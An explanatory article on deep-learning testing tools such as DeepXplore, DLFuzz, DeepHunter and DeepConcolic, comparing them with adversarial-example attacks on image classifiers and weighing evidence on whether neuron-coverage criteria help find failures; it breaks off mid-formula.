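# Whether deep-learning testing tools found anything beyond adversarial examples

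## What would count as a finding beyond adversarial examples?

A deep-learning testing tool is a program that generates inputs to make a trained neural network fail. Software engineers began building these tools in 2017, borrowing ideas from the testing of ordinary programs, and reported thousands of failures. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) ran a tool of the same name on fifteen networks, including ones that read handwritten digits, classified photographs, steered cars and detected malware. Machine-learning researchers could already produce many failures with adversarial examples, which are inputs changed on purpose, usually by an amount too small to notice, so that the network gets them wrong. Critics soon asked whether the new tools were finding anything else, and the answer depends largely on what counts as a different kind of finding.

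### A classifier and its test set

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers, the brightness of each pixel in each colour, and returns a score for each possible class. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) defines the classifier's label for the picture as the class with the highest score. Layers of simple computing units called neurons turn the input into these scores. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between neurons until the network's labels mostly match those that people have given to a large set of example pictures, so no programmer writes the rules. A steering network works in the same way, except that it takes an image of the road and returns a single number, the angle of the steering wheel.

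Developers keep part of the labelled data out of training and use it to test whether the network has learned something general. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The network's accuracy is the share of test images it labels correctly.

That figure measures performance only on data from the same source as the training data, as Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) point out in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*. If the photographers rarely went out in fog, neither the training set nor the test set will contain many foggy images. If one test image in a thousand shows fog and the network gets every one of them wrong, accuracy falls by a tenth of a percentage point, which is easy to miss. Seca (2021), in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning*, traces the difficulty to the use of data as the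 standard of correctness in machine learning, even where the data misrepresent the problem.

Ordinary changes to images can lower accuracy by far more than a tenth of a percentage point. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) reports the accuracy of two well-known classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and on low-resolution copies of the same test photographs. VGG-19 fell from 72.7% to 63.3% and ResNet-50 from 75.9% to 68.8%. These drops came from reducing the resolution of every test photograph equally, without searching for difficult ones.

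### Adversarial examples, corruptions and rare scenes

The definition of an adversarial example needs a limit on the size of the change, since anyone can make a classifier "fail" by swapping a dog for a cat. Researchers set the limit with a norm, a formula that turns a whole list of pixel changes into one number. Write the changes as d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, with pixel values on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). Two norms are in common use:

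- The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, max |dᵢ|. A bound on it limits every pixel separately.
- The L2 norm is √(d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + …), the ordinary straight-line distance between the two pictures. A bound on it limits the total, so a large change in one place leaves less room elsewhere.

Digital images usually store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so an L-infinity bound of 4/255 lets each value change by at most four levels, which is very hard to see. If every pixel in a 784-pixel MNIST digit changes by the full 4/255, the L-infinity norm of the change is about 0.016 and the L2 norm is about 0.44. If only one pixel changes, from black to white, both norms are 1. The one-pixel change is therefore far larger in L-infinity norm but only about twice as large in L2 norm.

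Under such a bound, an adversarial example is a picture that the network labels wrongly, although it is within 4/255 at every pixel of a picture that the network labels correctly. For example, two copies of a palace photograph might look identical to a person, but the classifier labels one "palace" and the other "castle". The usual way to find the mislabelled copy is a gradient attack. A network is a differentiable function, so an attacker who has its weights can calculate how a small change in each pixel would raise or lower each score, and can repeatedly adjust the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error.

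Norms measure how much an image's pixels change, regardless of what the image shows. Dunn and colleagues give the example of a dog that moves to another spot on a lawn. The picture's meaning stays the same, but so many pixels change that the L2 distance is large. They report that researchers typically allow an L2 change of at most 3 on ImageNet, while a well-chosen change of 22 can turn a picture into one of a different class. A small bound keeps the right answer fixed, but it also excludes nearly all the changes that occur in everyday photographs.

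Failures caused by natural corruption or rare scenarios would count as findings beyond adversarial examples. Natural corruption is degradation that occurs without an attacker, such as fog, blur, sensor noise or poor light. A rare scenario is a real but uncommon object, scene or traffic situation that the training data hardly contain, though the image itself may be clear. Pei and colleagues open with an example of a rare scenario, the crash of a Tesla whose autopilot did not recognise a white trailer, high off the ground and against a bright sky, as an obstacle.

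These categories blur in the case of DeepXplore, where the dispute began. The best-known picture in *DeepXplore* shows a road that bends left. A network built on Nvidia's DAVE-2 steering design turned left for the original image and right, into the guard rail, for a slightly darker copy. The change is a natural one, since roads get darker at dusk, but the tool produced the copy by following the networks' gradients, as an attacker would. Two 2019 papers therefore classified the tool differently. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* divides test inputs into adversarial and natural ones, and discusses DeepXplore with the work that aims at natural inputs. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, from the same group as the best-known criticism of coverage-guided tools, describes DeepXplore as a search for adversarial examples. The survey classified the tool by the kind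 of change it aims for, while the critics classified it by how it searches. Both choices are reasonable, so the label alone cannot settle what the tools found.

### Knowing the right answer

A failure is a wrong output, and testers can recognize one only if they know the right output. They call the source of that knowledge a test oracle, and the difficulty of obtaining it the oracle problem. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, give the example of a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. If it answers "false" for 1900, the tester needs some way of knowing that 1900 was not a leap year. There is a rule for leap years but none for labeling photographs. Dunn and colleagues observe that if a function gave the right label for every image, nobody would train a network to approximate it. People can label new images by hand, but they can't keep up with a tool that makes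 one every second. Testing tools work around this problem in three ways, each of which limits the kinds of failure they can find.

A testing tool can stay close to a seed, an existing input with a known label. It changes the seed so little that the label must still hold, and counts any different answer from the network as a failure. Gradient attacks rest on the same assumption. This approach can expose only one kind of fault, sensitivity to changes that should not matter. Larger changes can expose more kinds, but the picture may stop being recognisable as an input for the task, which is a loss of validity, or become a valid picture of something else, which is a loss of label preservation. Dunn and colleagues used an image-generating network to vary shapes, colours and backgrounds, and in their earlier experiments people judged that about 80% of the resulting images had kept the seed's label.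 That is enough to show that faults exist, but it makes counts of them less reliable, because for roughly one image in five the output counted as wrong may have been right.

Another way is differential testing, which runs several systems built for the same task on one input and treats disagreement as a sign of error. If one car's network steers left and the others steer right, Pei and colleagues reason, one of them is probably mistaken. The method needs no labels, but it does need the systems to make different mistakes, so Mughal and Bilal rate such a comparison by how independent the reference is. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) also warns that several implementations may share one error. The three networks that DeepXplore compared on each task differed in design but had learned from the same data. Where that data lacked some kind of scene, all three could easily give the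 same wrong answer, and the comparison would miss it. Differential testing is therefore weakest on rare scenarios, which Pei and colleagues gave as their reason for building the tool.

The remaining way is a metamorphic relation, a rule for how the output should respond to a given change of the input. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced the idea for conventional programs. For example, a tester who can't easily check whether a program has found the shortest route from x to y through a large network of points can run it again from y to x. If the two distances differ, the program has a bug. For a steering network, the corresponding rule is that the angle should stay the same, or nearly the same, when only the weather in the picture changes. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) says a key advantage of such rules is that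 they allow a huge number of tests without manual checking.

The value of the test then depends on the rule. Chen and colleagues note that their two-way check does not apply to a directed graph, where a link may run in one direction only. For the rule "fog should not change the steering", testers must decide how many degrees of difference to tolerate, and the rule does not apply when fog hides the road, because there is then no correct angle to preserve. A network can also obey the rule and still steer off the road in both clear weather and fog.

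### Four questions for each reported failure

In 2017 Pei and colleagues wrote that adversarial examples exercise only a small part of a network, which they put at 52.3% by neuron coverage (the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold). They added that, without manual checks, adversarial examples are confined to tiny, invisible changes. Li, Ma and colleagues replied in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) that the failures credited to high coverage more likely came from an "adversary-oriented search", which would mean the testing tools were themselves finding adversarial examples.

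Pei and colleagues were describing the reach of earlier attacks, while Li and colleagues were explaining why the new tools succeeded. Both could be right if an attack-like search sometimes finds a failure that fog or dusk would also have caused. It is more useful to ask the same four questions about each reported failure. These questions are a working test, not an agreed standard in the field.

1. Could the failure occur without an attacker?
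2. Is the right answer certain?
3. Was this kind of failure unknown to machine-learning researchers at the time?
4. Was the testing method needed, or would random changes or a gradient attack have found it?

The test should be whether a failure is realistically likely to occur without an attacker. Sensor noise could in principle reproduce any pattern of tiny pixel changes, but it is extremely unlikely to produce one particular harmful pattern, whereas mist comes every autumn. Failures that need an attacker still matter for security, but they matter less for ordinary reliability. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) raises the reliability concern again, warning that a tester who looks only at adversarial examples may miss failures on tricky but normal inputs.

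To be sure of the right answer, a tester needs a valid input whose correct label is unchanged or, for tools that compare models, some reason to say which model is wrong. Novelty has to be judged by the kind of failure, because every generated picture is new, and by the date of publication, because a failure that was new in 2017 may be a textbook case by 2026. A fair test of whether the method was needed gives random changes and gradient attacks the same seeds, limits on what they may alter and computing time as the tool.

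The answers differ for the darkened road. A camera can encounter that change without an attacker, and a reader who compares the two pictures can see that the road still bends left. Whether the finding was new depends on what others had published about lighting before October 2017. The case that the method was needed looks weak. Under its lighting constraint, DeepXplore could only add the same amount to every pixel or subtract it, so every picture it could reach from a given seed lay on a single scale from dark to bright. A tester without access to the network's gradients could have found the same crash by trying every level on that scale, at most 255 in each direction.

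## How do the tools generate failures, and how does this differ from an attack?

DeepXplore starts from an image that several networks agree on and changes it in steps until one network gives a different answer from the others. It follows gradients, as an attack does, but the two methods differ in what they maximise, what changes they allow and how they recognise a failure.

### DeepXplore step by step

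The user supplies a set of seeds, which need no labels, and at least two trained networks for the same task. As Pei and colleagues describe it, the tool then works through the seeds one at a time:

1. It takes a seed that all the networks put in the same class, c.
2. It picks one network at random, network j, to be the odd one out.
3. It calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect an objective, a number that rises as network j moves away from the others.
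4. It adjusts the result to fit a constraint, such as "only the lighting may change", and moves the image one step in the direction that remains.
5. It runs all the networks on the new image. If network j now disagrees with the others, it saves the image and goes on to the next seed. Otherwise it returns to step 3.

This repeated climbing is called gradient ascent. Training uses a very similar calculation to adjust the network's weights, but DeepXplore keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image instead.

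The objective has two parts. Write Fₖ(x)[c] for the confidence, between 0 and 1, that network k gives to class c for the image x. The first part rewards disagreement:

obj₁(x) = Σ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c], where the sum runs over every network except j.

The objective rises when the other networks stay confident in c and when network j loses confidence in it. λ₁ sets the weight of the second effect. Suppose there are three networks, λ₁ is 1, and all three start with a confidence of 0.9. The objective is then 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.9. A change that lowers only network j's confidence to 0.3 raises the objective to 1.5. A change that lowers all three to 0.3 reduces it to 0.3, so the search moves away from images that lower every network's confidence at once.

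The second part is λ₂ · fₙ(x), where fₙ(x) is the output of a neuron n that no test input has activated so far. The tool picks such a neuron at random at each step and adds this term to obj₁. Pei and colleagues included the term because a search for disagreement alone might keep finding versions of the same fault. They compared runs with the term to runs without it, where λ₂ was set to zero.

The coverage term is meant to raise neuron coverage. For a set of test inputs T, a set of neurons N and an activation threshold t, the definition is:

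NCov(T) = |{n in N : there exists an x in T with out(n, x) > t}| / |N|

Here out(n, x) is the output of neuron n for input x, and the vertical bars denote the size of a set. Suppose a network has four neurons, A to D. One image activates A and B, and another activates B and C. Together they activate three of the four neurons, so coverage is 3/4.

The formula printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all" in place of "there exists". With "for all", only B would count, coverage would be 1/4, and adding a test could never raise it. This must be a slip, since Pei and colleagues elsewhere count a neuron as covered if its output passes the threshold for at least one input. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) also uses "there exists" in the requirement.

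### Three constraints on images

Without a constraint, gradient ascent would adjust each pixel independently and could produce the faint patterns typical of an attack. Pei and colleagues therefore modify the gradient before every step. They used three constraints for images:

- For lighting, the average of the gradient over the whole image decides whether the tool brightens or darkens every pixel equally.
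- For a single obstruction, the tool changes only the pixels inside one rectangle, which it may place anywhere. The rectangle stands for something that covers part of the lens, by accident or on purpose.
- For dirt on the lens, the tool picks many tiny square patches and may only darken them.

These constraints leave the tool very different amounts of freedom. Lighting allows only that one choice at each step. Inside the rectangle, the tool still follows the gradient pixel by pixel, so it can fill the area with whatever pattern makes the networks disagree most. A leaf on the lens would not form such a pattern, so these failures are closer to those caused by a deliberately designed sticker than to accidental ones. The dirt patches lie in between, because the marks are plain but the tool chooses where they go.

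Lighting was the only image constraint behind the main failure counts. Pei and colleagues took 2,000 random seeds from the test set for each network and reported these numbers of disagreements:

| Task | First network | Second network | Third network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,073 | 1,968 | 827 |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 1,969 | 1,976 | 1,996 |
| Steering | 1,720 | 1,866 | 1,930 |
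| Malware in PDF files | 1,103 | 789 | 1,253 |
| Malware in Android apps | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The tool stops working on a seed after its first success, so the counts are roughly success rates. They run from 41% to 98% for the digit networks and exceed 98% for all three photograph classifiers. Pei and colleagues chose the tool's settings to give many disagreements and high coverage, so these rates show how the tool performs when well tuned.

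The rates do not show how much the light had to change. The lighting constraint fixes the kind of change but does not limit its size, apart from keeping pixel values valid. If the reported step size of 10 is taken literally, each step shifts every pixel by 10 of its 256 levels, so even the first step exceeds the bound of 4/255 that is common for adversarial examples. A shift of ten levels is still mild for everyday photography, but fifteen such steps would produce a very dark or very bright picture, and the counts do not distinguish between the two cases.

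Testing steering networks requires a further choice, because the equations refer to classes but a steering network returns an angle. Two networks will almost never return exactly the same angle, so the tester has to decide how far apart two angles must be to count as a disagreement. The number of failures depends on that threshold.

In the Android tests, the tool could only add entries to an app's manifest, the file that lists its components and permissions, so that the malware would keep working. Every seed led to a disagreement. Malware authors have a reason to make exactly such additions, so these failures matter because there is an attacker, and they provide little evidence about ordinary reliability.

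### The same search as an attack

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015). It makes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

The loss L measures the network's error on image x when the correct class is y. It is often the negative logarithm of the network's confidence in y. The gradient ∇L gives, for each pixel, how quickly the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so the attack moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient by exactly ε in a single step. This is the largest change an L-infinity bound of ε allows.

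Such a small change can have a large effect because it acts on all the pixels at once. For example, suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, with weights of 0.1 or −0.1. Changing one pixel by 4/255 shifts the score by less than 0.002, but changing every pixel by that amount, each in the harmful direction, shifts it by about 1.23. Random noise of the same strength has a much smaller effect because its contributions mostly cancel.

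Projected gradient descent repeats the step with a smaller size. After each step, it moves any pixel that is more than ε from its seed value back to the edge of the allowed range, which is the "projection" in the name. The attack often starts at a random point within that range. Repeating the step helps because real networks are nonlinear, so the best direction changes as the image changes.

DeepXplore's objective contains an attack of this kind. Without the other networks and the coverage term, the objective is just −λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c], and maximising it lowers one network's confidence in its original class. DeepXplore and a gradient attack therefore share the starting point, the derivatives and the step-by-step climb. Li and colleagues' phrase "adversary-oriented search" fairly describes this part of the tool.

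The remaining differences follow largely from the oracle problem. An attack keeps its changes within a small bound so that the seed's label stays correct. DeepXplore instead relies on the other networks to indicate whether the label still holds, and its objective favours changes that keep them confident in class c. If they still classify a much darker picture as a car, it probably still shows a car. The tool can therefore make visible changes without a person checking the label, as long as the other networks are right.

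Ben Braiek and Khomh (2018), in *On Testing Machine Learning Programs*, call differential testing a "pseudo-oracle". The term fits because a disagreement about the class proves that at least one network is wrong, but not which one, and agreement does not prove that any of them is right.

### An example with two pixels

Consider an image with only two pixels, whose brightness values are a and b, and two networks that each calculate a single score:

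s₁ = 2a + b − 1.3

s₂ = a + 2b − 1.3

Each network outputs class c if its score is positive. At the seed (0.5, 0.5), both scores are 0.2, so both networks output c.

Suppose network 2 is the odd one out. To keep the arithmetic short, this example omits the coverage term, sets λ₁ to 1 and uses scores in place of confidences. DeepXplore's objective is then s₁ − s₂ = a − b. Raising a and lowering b increases it, so the tool moves in the direction (1, −1). A step of 0.25 in that direction leads to (0.75, 0.25), where s₁ is 0.45 and s₂ is −0.05. The networks now disagree, and the tool saves the image.

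This step brightens one pixel and darkens the other, so it is possible only without the lighting constraint. Under the constraint, a and b stay equal, and both scores become 3a − 1.3. The two networks then agree at every brightness, so DeepXplore finds nothing from this seed.

Darkening the image to (0.4, 0.4) gives both networks a score of −0.1, so neither answers c any longer. If a person would still recognise class c in the darker image, both networks are wrong, but a differential tester would not report the error because the networks agree.

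A gradient attack finds this failure easily. The gradient of s₂ is (1, 2), so lowering either pixel lowers the score. A sign-gradient attack of size 0.1 on network 2 subtracts 0.1 from both pixels, giving (0.4, 0.4). Projected gradient descent with steps of 0.04 takes the pixels to 0.46, then 0.42, then 0.38, and moves them back to 0.40, the same point. The attack detects the failure by comparing the new answer with the seed's label, without using network 1.

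The point (0.4, 0.4) is therefore both an adversarial example and a picture taken in slightly worse light. The example also shows that differential testing misses any failure that all the compared networks share.

Pei and colleagues concede that DeepXplore cannot generate a test case for a mistake that all the tested networks make. They expected such mistakes to be uncommon because developers build and train most networks independently. The networks they tested shared training data, so they give little support to that expectation.

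DeepXplore depends strongly on differences between the networks it compares. One experiment measured how many steps the tool needed, averaged over 100 seeds, to find a first disagreement between a small digit-recognition network and variants trained on slightly different data. When the two training sets differed by a single image, the tool found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. It needed 616 steps when they differed by 100 images and 257 when they differed by 10,000. The number of disagreements therefore reflects how much the networks differ as well as how often they are wrong.

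### Later tools that test one network

Tools published in 2018 did not need a second network because they compared one network's answers before and after a change to the input. They could therefore catch a failure such as the one at (0.4, 0.4). But they needed another way to make sure that the change had not altered the right answer.

Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, did this by keeping the changes too small to see. The name refers to fuzzing, the practice of running a program on large numbers of altered inputs to make it misbehave. DLFuzz alters its inputs with gradients, and its objective is:

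obj = (sum of the confidences in the runner-up classes) − (confidence in the original class) + λ · (sum of the outputs of selected neurons)

By default, the tool uses ten neurons and the four classes that rank just below the original one. Without the neuron term, its objective is that of a gradient attack on one network. The tool can also keep only the sign of the gradient. Guo and colleagues call the results "adversarial inputs".

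DLFuzz keeps a modified image as a new seed for further changes if it raises coverage enough and its L2 distance from the original is under 0.02. This limit does not apply to failures, which include any image that changes the network's answer. The failures on MNIST had an average distance between 0.27 and 0.28, far below DeepXplore's average of 8.26.

Because the changes were small, the right answer for each altered picture was fairly certain. Guo and colleagues looked at all 366 failures and found none in which the picture had become something else. They also reported that DLFuzz found between 135% and 585% more failures than DeepXplore from 20 images per network. That comparison favours DLFuzz, since it can get several failures from one image and needs only one network's answer to change. DLFuzz finds adversarial examples more efficiently, but these results give no evidence of any other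 kind of failure.

*DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) uses random transformations instead of gradients. Four kinds change pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise), and four move the picture's contents (shifting, scaling, shearing and rotating). The tool works on batches of images and keeps a new batch for further changes if it raises coverage. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, describes the same loop as the typical design. A tool starts from seeds, alters them, and uses coverage to choose what to alter next. TensorFuzz, also from 2018, worked this way too but could only add noise.

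Random changes can pile up until a picture is unrecognisable, so DeepHunter has two safeguards. It moves the contents of each picture at most once, and it limits the changes to pixel values with this rule:

- If fewer than a share α of the pixels have changed, each of them may take any value.
- Otherwise, every pixel must have changed by less than β × 255 levels.

Both α and β lie between 0 and 1. If α is 0.02 and β is 0.2, up to 15 pixels in a 784-pixel image of a digit could change from black to white. If more pixels changed, each could move by at most 50 levels, which is over twelve times the bound of four levels. Rotation and the other movements do not count towards the limit, because the tool measures later changes against the picture as it looked after the movement.

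DeepHunter goes beyond small perturbations. Its blur, noise and brightness changes belong to the same families as natural corruptions, and its random search cannot target the pixel pattern a network is most vulnerable to. Xie and colleagues ran the tool for 24 hours on each combination of seven networks and six coverage measures. The total across the networks ranged from 19,500 to 54,200 failures, depending on the measure. In counting failures, they assumed that cautious settings preserve an image's label, whereas Guo and colleagues checked the images from DLFuzz by eye.

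One result suggests that many of DeepHunter's failures needed several transformations at once. When the tool was guided by neuron coverage on a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it soon stopped finding batches that raised coverage. After that it could only apply single transformations to the images it already had, and its failure count, reported in thousands, was zero. Xie and colleagues explain that one mild transformation seldom causes an error. Blur and poor light can occur together in a real photograph, for example at dusk, but a random combination of transformations may not resemble any real scene. DeepHunter's failures are closer to natural corruption than DLFuzz's, but the counts alone do not show how many of them a camera would ever record.

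Sun, Wu and colleagues built DeepConcolic to address a weakness of random mutation. Huang and colleagues point out that fuzzing produces many inputs but cannot guarantee that any of them will meet a particular test objective, such as activating a neuron that is hard to activate. DeepConcolic uses concolic ("concrete" plus "symbolic") testing, which alternates between running a program on actual inputs and solving equations that describe the program's behaviour.

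In the concrete phase, DeepConcolic runs the network on its current inputs and picks the one that comes closest to activating a neuron not yet covered. In the symbolic phase, it calculates a new input that does activate the neuron. This is feasible because of a common type of neuron, the rectified linear unit, which passes on a positive value unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Once the on or off state of each neuron is fixed, every value the network calculates is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The search for a suitable image then becomes a linear program, which can be solved quickly and exactly. The tool keeps the neurons in earlier layers on or off as before, switches the chosen neuron on, and finds the nearest image to the old one that meets these conditions.

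For example, suppose a first-layer neuron in a network with two input pixels, a and b, has the value a + 2b − 1.7. At (0.5, 0.5) the value is −0.2, so the neuron is off. The smallest change in L-infinity norm that brings the value to 0, the threshold for switching on, raises both pixels by about 0.067. Like the fast gradient sign method, the tool moves every pixel by the same amount, but it does so to switch on a neuron inside the network rather than to cause a wrong answer.

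DeepXplore and DLFuzz include the wrong answer in the objective they maximise, whereas DeepConcolic first generates a set of tests and then checks it for failures, meaning pairs of inputs that are close together but receive different labels. Sun and colleagues count this separation as an advantage. DeepConcolic can measure closeness with the L-infinity norm or, using a different optimisation method, with the L0 norm, which is the number of pixels changed. L0 doesn't limit how much each pixel changes, so a change can be visible even if it affects very little of the picture.

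DeepConcolic thus uses small perturbations both to search for failures and to define them. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021) presents the tool as an aid to designing safety-critical systems, but DeepConcolic's check cannot report a failure that appears only after a large change, such as heavy fog. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018), which uses the same concolic method alongside a gradient-based search, states the restriction: "Bugs here refer to adversarial examples."

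## Does neuron coverage help to find failures?

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as a guide to the untested parts of a network, just as code coverage shows programmers which lines no test has run. DeepXplore's inputs reached on average 34.4% more neuron coverage than random test inputs and 33.2% more than adversarial examples. That advantage matters only if higher coverage helps to find more failures, or failures of a different kind.

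### DeepXplore with and without its coverage term

DeepXplore found fewer failures with the coverage term than without it in all three pairs of runs that Pei and colleagues compared:

| Pair of runs | Disagreements without the term | Disagreements with the term | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871 | 776 | −11% |
| 2 | 789 | 680 | −14% |
| 3 | 734 | 658 | −10% |

This is probably because a step towards activating a new neuron is seldom the step that most increases disagreement, so the search takes longer to reach a failure.

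Pei and colleagues defended the coverage term by arguing that it made the failures more diverse. They measured diversity as the average L1 distance between a generated image and its seed. L1 distance is the sum of the absolute pixel changes, so it measures how far each image has moved from its seed, not how much the failures differ from one another. Brightening every pixel of a 784-pixel digit by 0.1 gives an L1 distance of 78.4, and brightening it by 0.3 gives 235.2. A set of digits brightened by 0.3 would therefore count as three times as diverse as a set brightened by 0.1, although both sets test only brightness. DeepXplore's comparison shows that the coverage term produced fewer failures with larger changes, but not that they were failures of another kind.

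### Criteria beyond neuron coverage

Neuron coverage also depends heavily on the activation threshold, which has no obviously correct value. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, measured coverage for a small digit-recognition network with 478 neurons, after scaling each layer's outputs to between 0 and 1. The original images covered 96% of the neurons at a threshold of 0, 15% at 0.5 and 4% at 0.75.

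Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues proposed several finer criteria in 2018 under the name DeepGauge. Three of them start by recording the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training data:

- k-multisection coverage divides the range between these two values into k equal sections. It is the share of all sections, over all neurons, that at least one test reaches.
- Boundary coverage looks outside the range. Each neuron has one region below its lowest training output and one above its highest, and the criterion is the share of these regions that the tests reach.
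- Strong activation coverage counts only the regions above the highest training output.

Suppose a network has two neurons. On the training data, neuron A's outputs ranged from 0 to 10 and neuron B's from 0 to 4. Each range is divided into k = 5 equal sections. One test image gives A = 3 and B = 1, and another gives A = 11 and B = 3.9. Together, the images cover one of A's sections and two of B's, so k-multisection coverage is 3/10. The value 11 lies above A's range, so boundary coverage is 1/4 and strong activation coverage is 1/2. With a threshold of 0.5 on the raw outputs, the first image alone gives full neuron coverage, so the second image doesn't increase it, even though A's output is outside its training range.

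DeepGauge also includes top-k coverage, the share of neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one test. Sun and colleagues looked at connections instead of single neurons. Their sign-sign coverage measures whether the tests show that a change of sign in one neuron can independently change the sign of a neuron in the next layer.

In 2019, Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed another measure, surprise adequacy, which is how much a network's response to a test differs from its responses to the training data. They record the outputs of the neurons in a chosen layer as a list of numbers, called an activation trace. The likelihood version estimates how probable a test's trace is, given the traces of training examples in the class that the network predicted. Less probable traces are more surprising. The distance version finds the training trace of the predicted class that is nearest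 to the test's trace. It divides the distance between these two traces by the distance from that training trace to the nearest training trace of another class. Surprise coverage divides a range of surprise values into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach.

These criteria are somewhat less coarse than neuron coverage, but they still require evidence that higher-scoring test sets are better at revealing errors.

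### The argument of 2019

Code coverage has a clear connection to errors in ordinary programs. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* attributes its usefulness to two properties. First, inputs that run the same part of a program tend to behave alike, either all triggering an error or none, so one test can represent many. For example, if a line divides by a variable that is always zero there, any input that reaches the line exposes the mistake. Second, inputs that run different parts are varied, so reaching high coverage requires testing unusual cases where rare errors may occur.

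Neurons don't provide such a division. Every image passes through the whole network, and many neurons contribute to each answer. Two images that activate the same neurons can receive different labels, one right and one wrong, because the label depends on the neurons' exact outputs, not on which neurons passed a threshold.

Li and colleagues used this difference to criticize the reported successes. The finer criteria divide the possible network states into more cells than any collection of images could fill. Just ten neurons with 1,000 sections each give 10³⁰ possible combinations. In preliminary experiments, Li and colleagues found adversarial examples throughout this space, while the available natural images were very sparse.

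A tool that searches for adversarial examples can therefore find them almost anywhere, whether or not it raises coverage, which is why Li and colleagues credited the search rather than the coverage. Natural failures are harder to find this way. Most cells contain no natural image, so reaching a new one is little evidence of how likely an ordinary mistake is.

Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, summarise this by saying that the criteria are too coarse for adversarial examples and too fine for misclassified natural inputs. They add that Li and colleagues also tested natural inputs and found no correlation between a test set's structural coverage (coverage of neurons or their output ranges) and the number of images misclassified in it. Li and colleagues' study was a short exploration on two datasets, so it offered more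 a plausible explanation than a general result. Larger studies followed within about a year.

### Test sets of equal size

*Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) first showed why earlier evidence for the finer criteria was unreliable. Researchers had added adversarial examples to a test set, seen coverage rise, and concluded that the criterion responded to such examples, although adding inputs of any kind usually raises coverage. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, 5,000 test images gave a k-multisection coverage of 58.53%. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised it to 63.83%, and adding 5,000 ordinary test images instead raised it to 64.50%.

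They therefore compared sets of equal size. Their study covered nine combinations of a network and a dataset, including digit and photograph classifiers, two steering networks and a network that recognises spoken words. For each combination, they built 500 sets at each of three sizes, mixing original and altered inputs in random proportions. They calculated the Spearman correlation between coverage and the share of altered inputs. This correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 if the sets with more altered inputs always have higher coverage, −1 if they always have lower coverage, and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

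The original neuron coverage performed poorly. Over 29 combinations of network and alteration method, its correlation with the share of altered inputs ranged from −0.86 to 0.34 for sets of 1,000. Chen and colleagues call a correlation moderate from 0.4 upwards, so neuron coverage never reached even a moderate positive value. The finer criteria did little better:

- k-multisection coverage had a moderate or stronger positive correlation in only one of the 29 cases, and a negative one in 13.
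- Strong activation coverage, the best of the five structural criteria, had a moderate or stronger positive correlation in five cases, no significant correlation in 12 and a negative one in three.

The lowest value for neuron coverage, −0.86, came from a steering network tested with random lighting changes. Sets with more of these altered road images covered fewer neurons, perhaps because dim images leave more neurons below the threshold. A tester who preferred the sets with the highest coverage would therefore have avoided images with changed lighting, one of the conditions that DeepXplore was meant to explore.

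The study's main comparison excludes sign-sign coverage because it takes too long to calculate. In a smaller experiment with 200 test sets, one CIFAR-10 classifier and one gradient attack, sign-sign coverage had a correlation of −0.54 with the share of adversarial examples. This is a clear negative result, but a single case cannot support a general claim about the criterion.

Surprise coverage did better. Its likelihood version had a moderate or stronger positive correlation for five of the nine networks. The correlation was at least 0.91 for the digit classifier under all four attacks, but close to zero for ResNet-50, one of the two ImageNet classifiers. Chen and colleagues suggest that the measure works less well when a network is often wrong, because it compares each test with training examples of the class the network predicted.

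The result was also sensitive to the upper limit on surprise, which the user sets so that the measure ignores irrelevant pictures, such as an apple in a test of a traffic-sign classifier. When Chen and colleagues lowered the limit to exclude roughly the most surprising tenth of the inputs, the correlation for the digit classifier under one attack fell from 0.91 to −0.21. The method gives no rule for choosing the limit, so a tester could easily get it wrong.

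### Searching for coverage directly

A correlation between existing test sets does not show what happens when a tool tries to raise coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this by adding a coverage goal to two gradient attacks, projected gradient descent and the Carlini-Wagner attack. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for a change δ that fools the network while staying small. In the extended version it minimises:

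α · L(x + δ, y) + ‖δ‖∞ + λ · Σ div(outₗ(x + δ), U)

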